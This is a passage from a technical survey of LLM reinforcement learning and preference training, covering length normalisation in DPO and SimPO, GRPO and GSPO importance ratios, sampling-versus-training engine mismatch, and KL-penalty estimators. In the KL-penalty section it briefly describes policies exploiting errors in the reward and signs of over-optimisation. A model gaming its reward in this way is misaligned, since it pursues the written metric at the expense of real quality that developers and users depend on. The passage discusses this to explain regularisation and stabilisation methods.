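In preference training, the average also changes the target. Length-normalised DPO replaces the summed log-ratio in each implicit reward with its mean per token. If the policy fits the preferences perfectly, then (β/|y|) log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals the true reward minus a constant c(x), where |y| is the number of tokens. Solving for the policy gives

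p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(|y| (r(x, y) − c(x))/β)

where c(x) takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ordinary tilted target has the same form without the factor |y|. With the factor, the penalty is in effect weaker for longer answers.

Suppose β = 500, and two answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have a reward one point above c(x). The normalised target makes the short answer 1.22 times as probable as under the reference model and the long one 7.4 times. If both rewards are one point below c(x), the factors are 0.82 and 0.14. The ordinary target would give both answers the same factor in each case. Normalising therefore increases the effect of reward on a long answer's probability, whether the reward is above or below c(x).

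Training usually stops well before the policy reaches its target, and the sum can then cause a different kind of length bias. Suppose the policy has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in both a preferred answer of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 500. The summed log-ratios are 1 and 5, so the rejected answer appears better by 4, but the averages are equal. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, gives this effect as its reason for using the average. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be longer, the policy can lower the loss by slightly raising the probability of every token in long answers, whatever their quality.

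*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues instead that the sum can favour short answers, because longer ones have lower log-probabilities. The raw log-probabilities do favour short answers, but DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability from each, so both log-ratios start at zero regardless of length.

### Evidence from preference training

SimPO has no reference model to cancel the effect of length, so it depends more on averaging the log-probability over tokens. In *SimPO* (2024), removing the division by length did more harm than any other change tested. Without it, the model ranked pairs wrongly when the preferred answer was shorter, and it gave higher average log-probabilities to longer text. A likely reason is that a long preferred answer starts with a much lower total log-probability than a short rejected one. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected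 one has 100 tokens with an average of −1, the preferred answer needs an average above −0.5 to have the higher total. Training on many such pairs teaches the model to make long text too probable.

SimPO's reward ranks answers by their likelihood at generation time only if likelihood means the average log-probability per token. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes this ranking as an advantage over DPO's reward, which it says often ranks answers differently. Answer B above has the higher SimPO reward, but a model that samples normally is far less likely to produce that exact answer than to produce A.

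Switching from sums to averages also requires a new β. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) separates two effects of β, which scales the gradient and sets how far apart the log-ratios must be before the loss levels off. Khorasani and colleagues started from a β of 0.05 for sums and multiplied it by the median answer length in their dataset, 364.5 tokens, to get 18.225. If two answers of that length have summed log-ratios that differ by 20, a β of 0.05 gives a reward gap of 1, and the weight w on the pair's gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The averages differ by only 0.055. A β of 18.225 makes the gap 1 again, while the old β would make it 0.003 and leave w close to 0.5. For answers of other lengths, the rule gets only the order of magnitude right.

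Their full method also requires a larger reward gap for pairs in which the labellers' preference was strong, and it learns a scale for each prompt. The table reports results for these parts separately for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The middle columns show the share of comparisons won against ordinary DPO, according to a separate reward model. The last column shows length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

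| Method | Log-ratios or log-probabilities | 400 prompts | 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sum | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.4 |
| DPO with margins | Sum | 58.1 | 54.8 | – |
| DPO with margins | Average | 62.0 | 56.6 | 17.8 |
| DPO with margins and prompt scales | Average | 68.0 | 65.3 | 21.6 |
| SimPO | Average | 61.0 | 58.9 | 15.3 |

The second and third rows differ only in the normalisation and the matching β. The gain is 3.9 points on the smaller set of prompts and 1.8 on the larger one. The 95% intervals are about ±5 points on the smaller set and ±3.5 on the larger, and each method was trained only once. Most of the improvement on the larger set came from the learned prompt scales.

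Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, found that normalising by length can lower performance. Their version of DPO gives more weight to tokens that the model attends to when it judges the two answers. When they normalised by length, the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions, fell from 52.1% to 44.6%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.19 to 6.79 out of 10. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose slightly, from 60.8% to 62.0%. A badly chosen β probably doesn't explain the drops, because they raised it from 0.005 to 2.0, close to the 1.8 or so that Khorasani and colleagues' rule gives for their average answer length of about 360 tokens. Huang, Li and colleagues suspect that the normalised objective favours a high average reward per token at the expense of the total reward.

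Developers use the average in practice. *Limite 1B* used a β of 5, equivalent to about 0.014 for sums if the answers have 365 tokens. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a normalised DPO loss with a small margin and an extra term for the implicit rewards themselves, which can help keep probabilities from drifting. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, normalised all their runs because an earlier study had found that normalisation worked better than ordinary DPO. Several of their methods that combined seven reference models still failed with undefined numbers within five batches on a dataset with long answers, but trained normally on one with short answers. Wu and Echarghaoui suspect that length made training less stable.

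### Ratios between a new and an old policy

Length causes a similar problem in reinforcement learning. When a program takes several training steps on one batch of rollouts, all the steps after the first use samples from an older policy, π_old. The exact importance weight for a response is

π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x) = Πₜ wₜ, where wₜ = π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)/π_old(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This weight gives the right gradient on average, but its variance grows exponentially with length. If the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 0.02, the variance of the weight is exp(0.0004 |y|) − 1. That is 0.22 for 500 tokens, 6.4 for 5,000 and almost 3,000 for 20,000.

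PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token's gradient by its own ratio wₜ. This keeps the variance manageable but introduces a bias, because wₜ does not reflect changes in the probability of the text before the token. Suppose the new policy raises the probability of a response's first token from 50% to 90% and leaves the second token's probability unchanged. The exact weight for the response is 1.8, but the second token gets a weight of 1. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that classical theory still guarantees improvement if the two policies are close enough.

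Clipping is meant to keep them close. For a response with advantage A, GRPO maximises

(1/|y|) Σₜ min(wₜ A, clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where clip replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. Take ε = 0.2 and a token whose old probability was 0.10. If A is positive, the objective stops rising once the probability passes 0.12, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If A is negative, the same happens below 0.08. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided. If A is positive but other updates have pushed the token down to 0.05, its gradient remains active and pulls it back up. In Yao and colleagues' tests, a version that dropped tokens outside the range in both directions learned quickly at first but tended to collapse later.

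Clipping adds bias because it discards part of the gradient, and it does not limit every weight. For example, if A is negative and a token has become ten times as probable, its weight is still 10.

The factor 1/|y| is another choice between a sum and an average. GRPO penalizes each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens a quarter as much as it would in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Yao and colleagues note that practical programs typically divide by the total number of response tokens in the batch instead, which gives every token the same weight.

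### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, blame the token ratios for the sudden and often irreversible collapses they saw when training large models with GRPO. Their method, GSPO, which they developed at Alibaba for the Qwen models, uses the geometric mean of the ratios:

s = (π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x))^(1/|y|) = exp((1/|y|) Σₜ log wₜ)

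All the tokens in a response share this weight, and clipping keeps or drops the whole response. The table compares the ratios for two changes to a 5,000-token response.

| Change | Token ratios | Whole-response ratio | GSPO ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token becomes 0.1% more probable | 1.001 for each token | 148 | 1.001 |
| One token becomes ten times as probable | 10 for that token, 1 for the rest | 10 | 1.0005 |

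Because the GSPO ratio stays close to 1, its clipping range must be narrow. Zheng and colleagues let the ratio fall 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO's token ratios. If the response in the table has a positive advantage, GSPO drops it in both cases, while GRPO keeps every token in the first case and drops only one in the second.

An importance weight is right on average even for a single sample, so having few samples causes noise, not bias. Zheng and colleagues argue instead that the weight needs many samples to work, while GRPO has only one from each next-token distribution. They also argue that a reward for the whole response should be paired with a weight for the whole response, but GSPO's ratio is not the exact weight. In the first row of the table, it corrects by 0.1% where the exact correction is a factor of 148. GSPO has low variance because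 it barely corrects for the change in policy and relies on clipping to exclude responses whose probability has changed too much.

GSPO nevertheless outperformed GRPO in their experiments. They trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and made four updates per batch of rollouts. With the same computation and number of prompts, GSPO reached higher training accuracy and better results on competition mathematics and two programming benchmarks, while clipping about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO.

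The model is a mixture of experts. After one update, about 10% of the experts it used for the same rollout had changed, so the token ratios fluctuated widely. GRPO converged only with Routing Replay, which records the experts that the old policy used and makes the new policy use them too. GSPO converged without it because the fluctuations largely average out over a response.

### Later tests and criticism

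To test which part of GSPO matters, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with GSPO's clipping, once with the ratio as a weight and once without it. The learning curves mostly overlapped, as expected, because the ratio is within about a thousandth of 1 and multiplying the gradient by it changes almost nothing. This supports their view that the benefit comes from clipping.

They reached a similar conclusion about GRPO after training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. When they stopped weighting tokens by their ratios, the results changed little. Widening the clipping range from 0.2 on each side to 0.6 below and 2.0 above sped up learning without making it unstable, and a higher learning rate could not produce the same gain. These results count against the claim that noisy token weights are the main problem with GRPO. But the model was small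 and not a mixture of experts, so they did not test GRPO under the conditions in which Zheng and colleagues saw it collapse.

Routing Replay may still be useful with whole-response ratios. *ReSPO* (2026) tested it on another sequence-level method with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The runs with and without Routing Replay both completed all 1,024 updates, but Routing Replay raised the average training score late in the run by 1.84 percentage points and reduced the score's fluctuations by almost two-thirds. It also made responses much shorter, and almost none reached the length limit any more.

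Other critics object that GSPO treats a long chain of reasoning as a single unit. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a shared ratio hides which tokens deserve credit and that the narrow clipping range can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) proposes separate ratios for segments of a response. The objection about credit is weaker than it seems, because GRPO also gives every token the same advantage, and a token's ratio shows how much its probability has changed, not whether the token helped. For tasks where a developer can judge individual steps, Zheng and colleagues offer a variant that keeps the shared ratio but allows a different advantage for each token.

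Clipping whole responses wastes data. A response with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.00039 contributes its full gradient, while one with a ratio of 1.00041 contributes none. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes methods that gradually reduce the influence of large ratios instead, though most of them apply to individual tokens rather than whole responses.

Developers have adopted GSPO for agents, whose responses can be very long. *Glasseek* (2026) trains search agents with a method based on it. *Thomson* (2026) uses it for a mixture-of-experts model that writes reasoning and calls tools. The rollouts there can come from versions of the model up to five versions older than the current policy. Different parts of one response may come from different versions, so no single saved model could supply the right π_old. The program instead stores each token's log-probability when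 it samples the token.

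## Disagreement between the sampling engine and the training engine

Importance weights compare a token's new probability with its probability when the policy sampled it. In most reinforcement learning systems, one program (the sampling engine) samples the responses and another (the training engine) computes the gradients. The two engines give slightly different probabilities for the same token even when they run the same model weights.

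### Two engines for one model

Sampling and training make different demands on the hardware. A sampling engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates one token at a time for a constantly changing batch of requests. A training engine such as Megatron or FSDP processes complete responses, then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient. Developers use a specialised engine for sampling because sampling takes up so much of the training time. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a system in which it took about 80% of each training iteration.

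Both engines apply the same formulas, but computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. BF16, the 16-bit format that most developers use, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds up to 1.0078.

A language model adds up thousands of terms at a time, and engines split these sums among many processors. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, identify these splits as the main source of disagreement, because each engine uses the splits that make it fastest. A sampling engine also changes its splits as it runs, because it chooses its kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor, partly by the number of tokens in the batch. Xin,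 Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on SGLang changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

Mixture-of-experts models amplify these differences. In each layer, a router scores the experts for a token and activates those with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model uses. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang and then passed the answers through Megatron. About 10% of the routers chose different experts in the two engines, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the engines was about 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model, which uses all its weights for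 every token.

### Off-policy training by accident

For each sampled token, the gap between the engines is

δₜ = log π_train(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_sample(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where both engines use the same weights. If the sampling engine gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training engine gives it 0.55, δₜ is 0.095. Sometimes the engines even disagree about the most probable token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B continued "The problem states" with "that". The training engine's first choice was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 0.56.

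Training is then off-policy even if the developer makes only one update per batch. The average update is

Σ π_sample(y|x) A(y) ∇log π_train(y|x)

where A is the advantage, while the true policy gradient has π_train in both places. Baselines also stop being harmless, because the average of ∇log π_train is zero only over samples from π_train.

These errors do not fully cancel over a long response, because the sampling engine more often produces the tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the training engine does. The mean of δₜ is therefore negative, and equals −KL(π_sample, π_train). Suppose that at every position the sampling engine gives two tokens probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, while the training engine gives each 0.50. Each δₜ is then about −0.04 or +0.04, and the mean is only −0.0008. Over 5,000 tokens, the mean adds up to −4, so a typical response is about 55 times less probable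 under the training engine than under the sampling engine.

In a run with Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhu and colleagues compared the disagreement δₜ with the change in log-probability from one training step, which an importance weight is supposed to measure. Among equally uncertain tokens, the median size of δₜ was 65% to 96% of the median change.

### Training without the gap

To measure the harm from the gap, the same study removed it. Its sampling engine, VeXact, uses the training engine's model code and kernels and always adds numbers in the same order, so δₜ is exactly zero. The researchers compared VeXact with vLLM using REINFORCE, with one update per batch and no clipping, since clipping could hide the effect.

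Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on mathematics and validated on AIME 2024. The vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its validation reward then fell from 0.293 to 0.067 and its training reward from 0.574 to 0.255. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a validation reward of 0.534 and a training reward of 0.753. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact.

Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern with their own exact system, Unimatch. With ordinary engines, the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300, while the exact run kept improving. Two separate systems gave the same result, so a peculiarity of VeXact is unlikely to explain it, although both teams trained on the same set of mathematics problems. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the gap between the engines changes during training and proposes controlling it by lowering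 the learning rate.

### Why neither old probability works

GRPO usually takes several steps per batch, so it needs each token's old probability for the denominator of its ratio. The training engine can recompute this probability, or the program can reuse the one the sampling engine recorded.

Suppose the sampling engine gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training engine gives it 0.13. If the training engine recomputes the old probability, the ratio starts at 1, although the correct weight for a token drawn from the sampling engine is 1.3. If training reuses the sampling engine's probability, the ratio starts at 1.3, outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. In that case, if the advantage is positive, the token contributes nothing to the gradient, even before the first update.

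Recomputation and reuse both failed when the VeXact study trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The exact run's training reward stayed around 0.93. With recomputation, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to almost zero after about step 1,665. With reuse, it fell to about 0.4 and did not collapse further. The exact run was also the only stable one with two other random seeds.

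The researchers traced the failure of recomputation to a systematic bias. They calculated each token's contribution to the loss with both denominators and found that recomputation shifted it more for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones. Such a bias can build up from step to step in a way that random noise would not.

Reuse gives the right denominator, but the gradient still improves the training engine's version of the policy, and that improvement may not carry over to the sampling engine. In the first ten steps of a test on school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact. This supports the explanation, but ten steps cannot show that the effect caused the later decline.

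Under recomputation, the average KL divergence between the new and old policies stayed close to the exact run's value for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. Both probabilities in the KL came from the training engine, so it could not detect a disagreement with the sampling engine. Averaging over the batch also let positive and negative log-ratios cancel. Comparing the two engines directly is more informative. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the gap between the engines consistently grew before a collapse.

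### Weighting and rejecting samples

Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by min(e^δₜ, C), where C is often 2. The cap stops a few tokens from dominating the update. Like GRPO's token ratios, this weight does not correct for the text before the token. A weight for the whole response does correct for it, but varies so much that programs have to cap it or reject responses whose weight is too large.

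Zhu and colleagues' run collapsed both with and without truncation. The VeXact study combined truncation, capping token weights at 2, with rejection of every response whose total mismatch exceeded a threshold, and the resulting reward closely followed that of the exact run. Rejecting responses because the engines disagreed worked better than rejecting them because the policy had moved. But the method discards some useful responses, and a developer without an exact run for comparison can only guess at good thresholds.

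### Finer and coarser rounding

Qi and colleagues changed the number format instead. FP16 also uses 16 bits, but it uses 10 of them for precision, compared with 7 in BF16, so its steps are eight times finer. In FP16, adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1.0059 in either order. But FP16 has a smaller range. It cannot represent numbers above about 65,000, and very small gradients become zero unless the program multiplies the loss by a large factor and later divides the gradients by it. Common training software already does this.

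The mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. To test how this affected learning, the team selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts. A sound algorithm should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training program and 84% in another before it collapsed. Truncated importance weights on each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but did not prevent the collapse. Rejecting whole responses kept training stable, but accuracy rose slowly and stopped at 95%. In FP16, a simple policy gradient with importance weights reached 99%. It also scored 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% for the rejection method.

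Part of the difference may come from what Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. Weights and rejection correct the gradient for the training engine's version of the policy, but users receive answers from the sampling engine's version. Reducing the mismatch between the engines narrows this gap.

Many developers are moving to 8-bit numbers, which round more coarsely but make sampling faster. Qiu and colleagues sampled in FP8 and trained in BF16, which reduced the time per token and gave a speed-up of 10–20% for a dense model and 30–50% for a mixture-of-experts model. With truncated weights, the dense model learned about as well as in BF16, but it learned noticeably worse without them. For the mixture-of-experts model, keeping the router in BF16 was enough to bring the mismatch close to that of ordinary sampling.

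### Measuring the gap in log-odds

In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared token log-probabilities from the two engines for a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE, and a dense model. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.34 for the mixture of experts and 0.08 for the dense model. For the mixture of experts, the standard deviation was 0.46 on tokens where the engines chose different experts in at least seven of the 24 layers, and still 0.24 where they chose the same experts in every layer. Disagreement about the current token's experts is therefore only part of the cause. Different choices for earlier tokens may account for some of the rest.

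The team then separated the disagreement from the model's confidence. Let p be the training engine's probability for a token, q the sampling engine's, and ε the difference in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)). The importance weight is then

p/q = p + (1 − p)e^ε

With ε = 1, the weight is 2.55 for a token with p = 0.1 but 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. The spread of ε hardly depended on confidence, so a given ε is about equally unusual for any token. A fixed cap on the weight therefore acts mostly on uncertain tokens and can miss serious disagreements about confident ones. For example, a token with p = 0.99 and q = 0.64 has an ε of 4, which is very rare, but its weight of 1.54 is below the usual cap of 2.

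Calibrated importance sampling caps e^ε at 1 + λ, which is the same as capping the weight at 1 + λ(1 − p). With λ = 2.3, the weight's cap is 3.07 for p = 0.1 and 1.02 for p = 0.99. A small minimum for 1 − p keeps rounding in the stored probabilities from affecting the cap.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for three mixture-of-experts models, each trained with three random seeds. IcePop is an existing method that drops tokens whose weight is below 0.5 or above 5.

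| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Weights capped at 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Rejection of whole responses | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Calibrated weights | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Calibrated weights scored highest on all three models, but beat IcePop by less than one point on each. Yu and colleagues tuned λ on Qwen1.5-MoE and left the other methods at their default settings. With every value of λ they tried except the one they chose, their method scored below IcePop on that model. Rejection did poorly because it discarded 95% of the responses. FP16 barely helped, unlike in Qi and colleagues' experiments. This may be because these runs lasted only 87 steps, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens, and the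 uncorrected runs did not collapse.

### A few extreme tokens

A single token can start a collapse, according to *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model. In the problematic responses, one or a few tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the sampling engine and about 0.01 in the training engine, while the other tokens' probabilities differed by only about 0.001. As such responses became more common, the gradients grew, the model's output became more random and the reward eventually fell. Truncated and masked weights delayed the collapse by only a few steps.

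A cap does not help, probably because the extreme token's weight is 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, far below any cap. That token hardly affects the update, but the tokens after it keep weights near 1, although they continue a text that is very unlikely under the training engine. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found a similar pattern when training on samples from older policies. Removing only the tokens with very low ratios did not prevent a collapse, because the tokens that followed them caused most of the damage.

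Such a token barely changes a ratio averaged over the whole response, like GSPO's. LongCat-Next therefore filters its data by the absolute difference between the two probabilities of each token.

### Replaying the choice of experts

For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues proposed Rollout Routing Replay. The sampling engine records which experts it used for each token, and the training engine uses the same ones. The training engine still calculates each expert's weight from its own router scores, so the router continues to learn. The older Routing Replay, which Zheng and colleagues used with GRPO, reuses the expert choices from an earlier pass of the training engine, so it does not remove the disagreement with the sampling engine.

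Replay halved the KL divergence between the engines, to about the level of the dense model, and made large disagreements ten times rarer. The table shows runs of up to 180 steps with one update per batch, starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base or from a fine-tuned version of it. Each score is the average over four mathematics benchmarks at the run's best checkpoint.

| Method | Fine-tuned: score | Fine-tuned: collapse | Base: score | Base: collapse |
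|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 | step 60 | 61.7 | step 105 |
| With truncated weights | 66.2 | step 105 | 69.2 | none |
| With replay | 71.8 | none | 70.7 | none |
| With both | 70.1 | none | 69.2 | none |

Adding truncated weights to replay did not help. Replay also prevented a collapse in a software engineering task and raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, from 31.8% to 38.6%. In *Relax* (2026), a report on a training system, replay reduced the mismatch by about 38% for the same model, but the reward rose equally well without it.

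### Identical results to the last bit

Exact agreement requires batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. SGLang and vLLM offer modes that do this by using one conservative kernel for each operation, but these modes are much slower. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that results change when the engine switches between them. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that determine the choice of kernel and fixes them in advance. When the training engine used the same kernels and settings, every log-probability matched exactly. A GRPO run in BF16 then stayed stable, while the same run with the standard engine collapsed.

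Detent requires both engines to add numbers in the same order, which can rule out the fastest way of dividing the work. Sometimes the engines cannot use the same order at all. For example, a training engine may divide a long response among processors according to its final length, which is unknown during sampling. Unimatch makes the order irrelevant. Where possible, each processor computes complete results, so there are no partial sums to add. Elsewhere, Unimatch converts the partial sums to integers before adding them. For example, multiplying 1, 0.003 and 0.003 by 10,000 gives 10,000, 30 and 30, which add to 10,060 in any order.

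The costs below are relative to ordinary engines without the remedy.

| Remedy | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Token weights | −0.5% to +3.5% time per step (Yu and colleagues) |
| FP16 for both engines | no loss of speed (Qi and colleagues) |
| 32-bit sampling with BF16 training | sampling almost three times slower (Qi and colleagues) |
| Routing replay | 3.45% (Ma and colleagues); 1.9% or 32%, depending on the training system (*Relax*) |
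| Batch-invariant modes of SGLang and vLLM | 1.6 to 10.3 times the time per token when serving users (Xin and colleagues) |
| Detent | 3% more sampling time per token, up to 18% more time per step (Xin and colleagues) |
| Unimatch | −2% to +4% time per step (Zhu and colleagues) |

Estimates of the overhead from the weighting methods vary widely. Qi and colleagues estimate that the extra pass through the training engine takes about 25% of the training computation, and Zhu and colleagues measured increases of up to 47% in step time for algorithmic remedies. Exact agreement between the engines used to add far more overhead. Zhu and colleagues report that forcing both engines to add numbers in the same order can reduce training throughput by up to 91%, so developers mainly used such systems to debug failed runs.

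DeepSeek had adopted batch-invariant kernels by June 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* describes kernels that produce bitwise identical results in pretraining, fine-tuning and use, with overhead the company calls minimal. For attention, one kernel handles each sequence on a single processor core, and another adds its terms in the same order as the first. Using the same kernels after release also closes the deployment gap. The gap returns if someone else runs the model with different software or in a coarser number format.

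## Penalties that keep the model near a reference

Even an exact gradient improves only the reward the developer wrote down, which is rarely a perfect measure of quality. The KL penalty subtracts β KL(π_θ, π_ref) from the average reward, so moving the policy away from the reference model raises the objective only when the gain in reward exceeds the added penalty. Developers hope this will stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward and preserve abilities that the reward does not measure. Lambert's *Regularization* lists signs that training has gone too far, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, too many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is readable but badly wrong.

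### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ strings of 100 tokens, so programs estimate the sum from rollouts. For each sampled token, let u = π_ref/π_θ be the ratio of the two models' probabilities, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The two usual estimators are

K1 = −log u

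K3 = u − 1 − log u

K1 averages to the KL divergence by definition. K3 has the same average because the mean of u over the policy's samples is Σ π_θ (π_ref/π_θ) = Σ π_ref = 1.

Suppose the policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each and the reference model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. K1 is −0.59 for the first answer and 1.61 for the second, while K3 is 0.21 and 0.81. Both average 0.51, the true divergence, but many developers prefer K3 because it varies much less and is never negative.

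### In the reward or in the loss

A program can subtract either estimator's estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. If the estimate is in the reward, the program treats it as a constant and multiplies it by ∇log π_θ, as it does with any reward. If the estimate is in the loss, the program differentiates it.

Whether K goes in the loss or the reward matters because the gradient of E_π[K] has two parts, as it does for DPG's weights. Putting K in the loss computes only E_π[∇K], and putting it in the reward computes only E_π[K ∇log π_θ]. An estimator can therefore have the right expected value and still give the wrong gradient.

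Because the reference model is frozen, ∇K1 = ∇log π_θ. The expected value of this gradient over the policy's samples is zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias to the policy gradient. Putting K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, whatever the value of β. The full gradient of the KL penalty comes from putting K1 in the reward, since the only other term is the expected value of ∇K1, which is zero.

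For K3, ∇K3 = −u ∇log π_θ + ∇log π_θ. The second term again averages to zero, and the first gives

−E_π[u ∇log π_θ] = −Σ π_ref ∇log π_θ = ∇KL(π_ref, π_θ)

Using K3 in the loss penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one intended, which leads to a different best policy. Using K3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the gradient of this opposite KL divergence.

The table shows the average push on the first answer's logit when β = 1, for a policy with one logit per answer. The first column uses the example above. In the second column, the policy gives the first answer too much probability, so a penalty should lower that answer's logit.

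| Estimator and placement | Policy (0.5, 0.5), reference (0.9, 0.1) | Policy (0.99, 0.01), reference (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | −0.49 |
| K3 in both | 0.55 | −0.05 |

In the second column, including K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference model. When the policy samples its rare second answer, u is 50 and K3 is 45. Subtracting 45 from the reward makes that answer even rarer, although the policy already gives it too little probability.

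Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the squared estimator, (log u)²/2, has the opposite problem. Its average is wrong (0.73 instead of 0.51 in the first example), but putting it in the loss gives the right gradient because its derivative is −log u ∇log π_θ. They warn that the mistaken placements may affect popular open-source training libraries, and note that the published pseudocode for GRPO differentiates K3.

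With longer responses, a loss that handles each token separately leaves out how that token affects later prefixes, as in on-policy distillation. K3 in the loss then compares next-token distributions on the policy's own prefixes, and Tang and Munos note that the result is not even part of the gradient of a divergence between whole responses. K1 in the reward avoids this problem if each token's penalty also includes the K1 values of later tokens.

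### Testing the four combinations

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested whether these differences affect real training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with RLOO, sampling five responses per problem and using only fresh rollouts. They tried each combination with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

K1 in the loss should have matched training without a penalty. It did in the stable runs, but Llama became unstable at every penalty strength except 0.1, and Qwen became unstable in some runs, plausibly because of the added noise. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every strength in both models, as might be expected given its tendency to push in the wrong direction.

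K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both gave stable training, but K1 in the reward produced better models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the advantage was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%).

Shah and colleagues also tested K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing part of the gradient without switching to K1. Qwen then did better than with K3 in the loss alone. This setup scored best on the science tests, while K1 in the reward scored best on mathematics. The results suggest that the correct gradient matters more than the choice between K1 and K3. The researchers could not explain the gains by the policies' entropy or their divergence from the reference model.

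However, a penalty with the correct gradient is not necessarily worth using. In both stable set-ups, smaller values of β gave better results. On CodeIO, where a model predicts the inputs or outputs of short programs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did best with no penalty. K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward again tended to worsen results.

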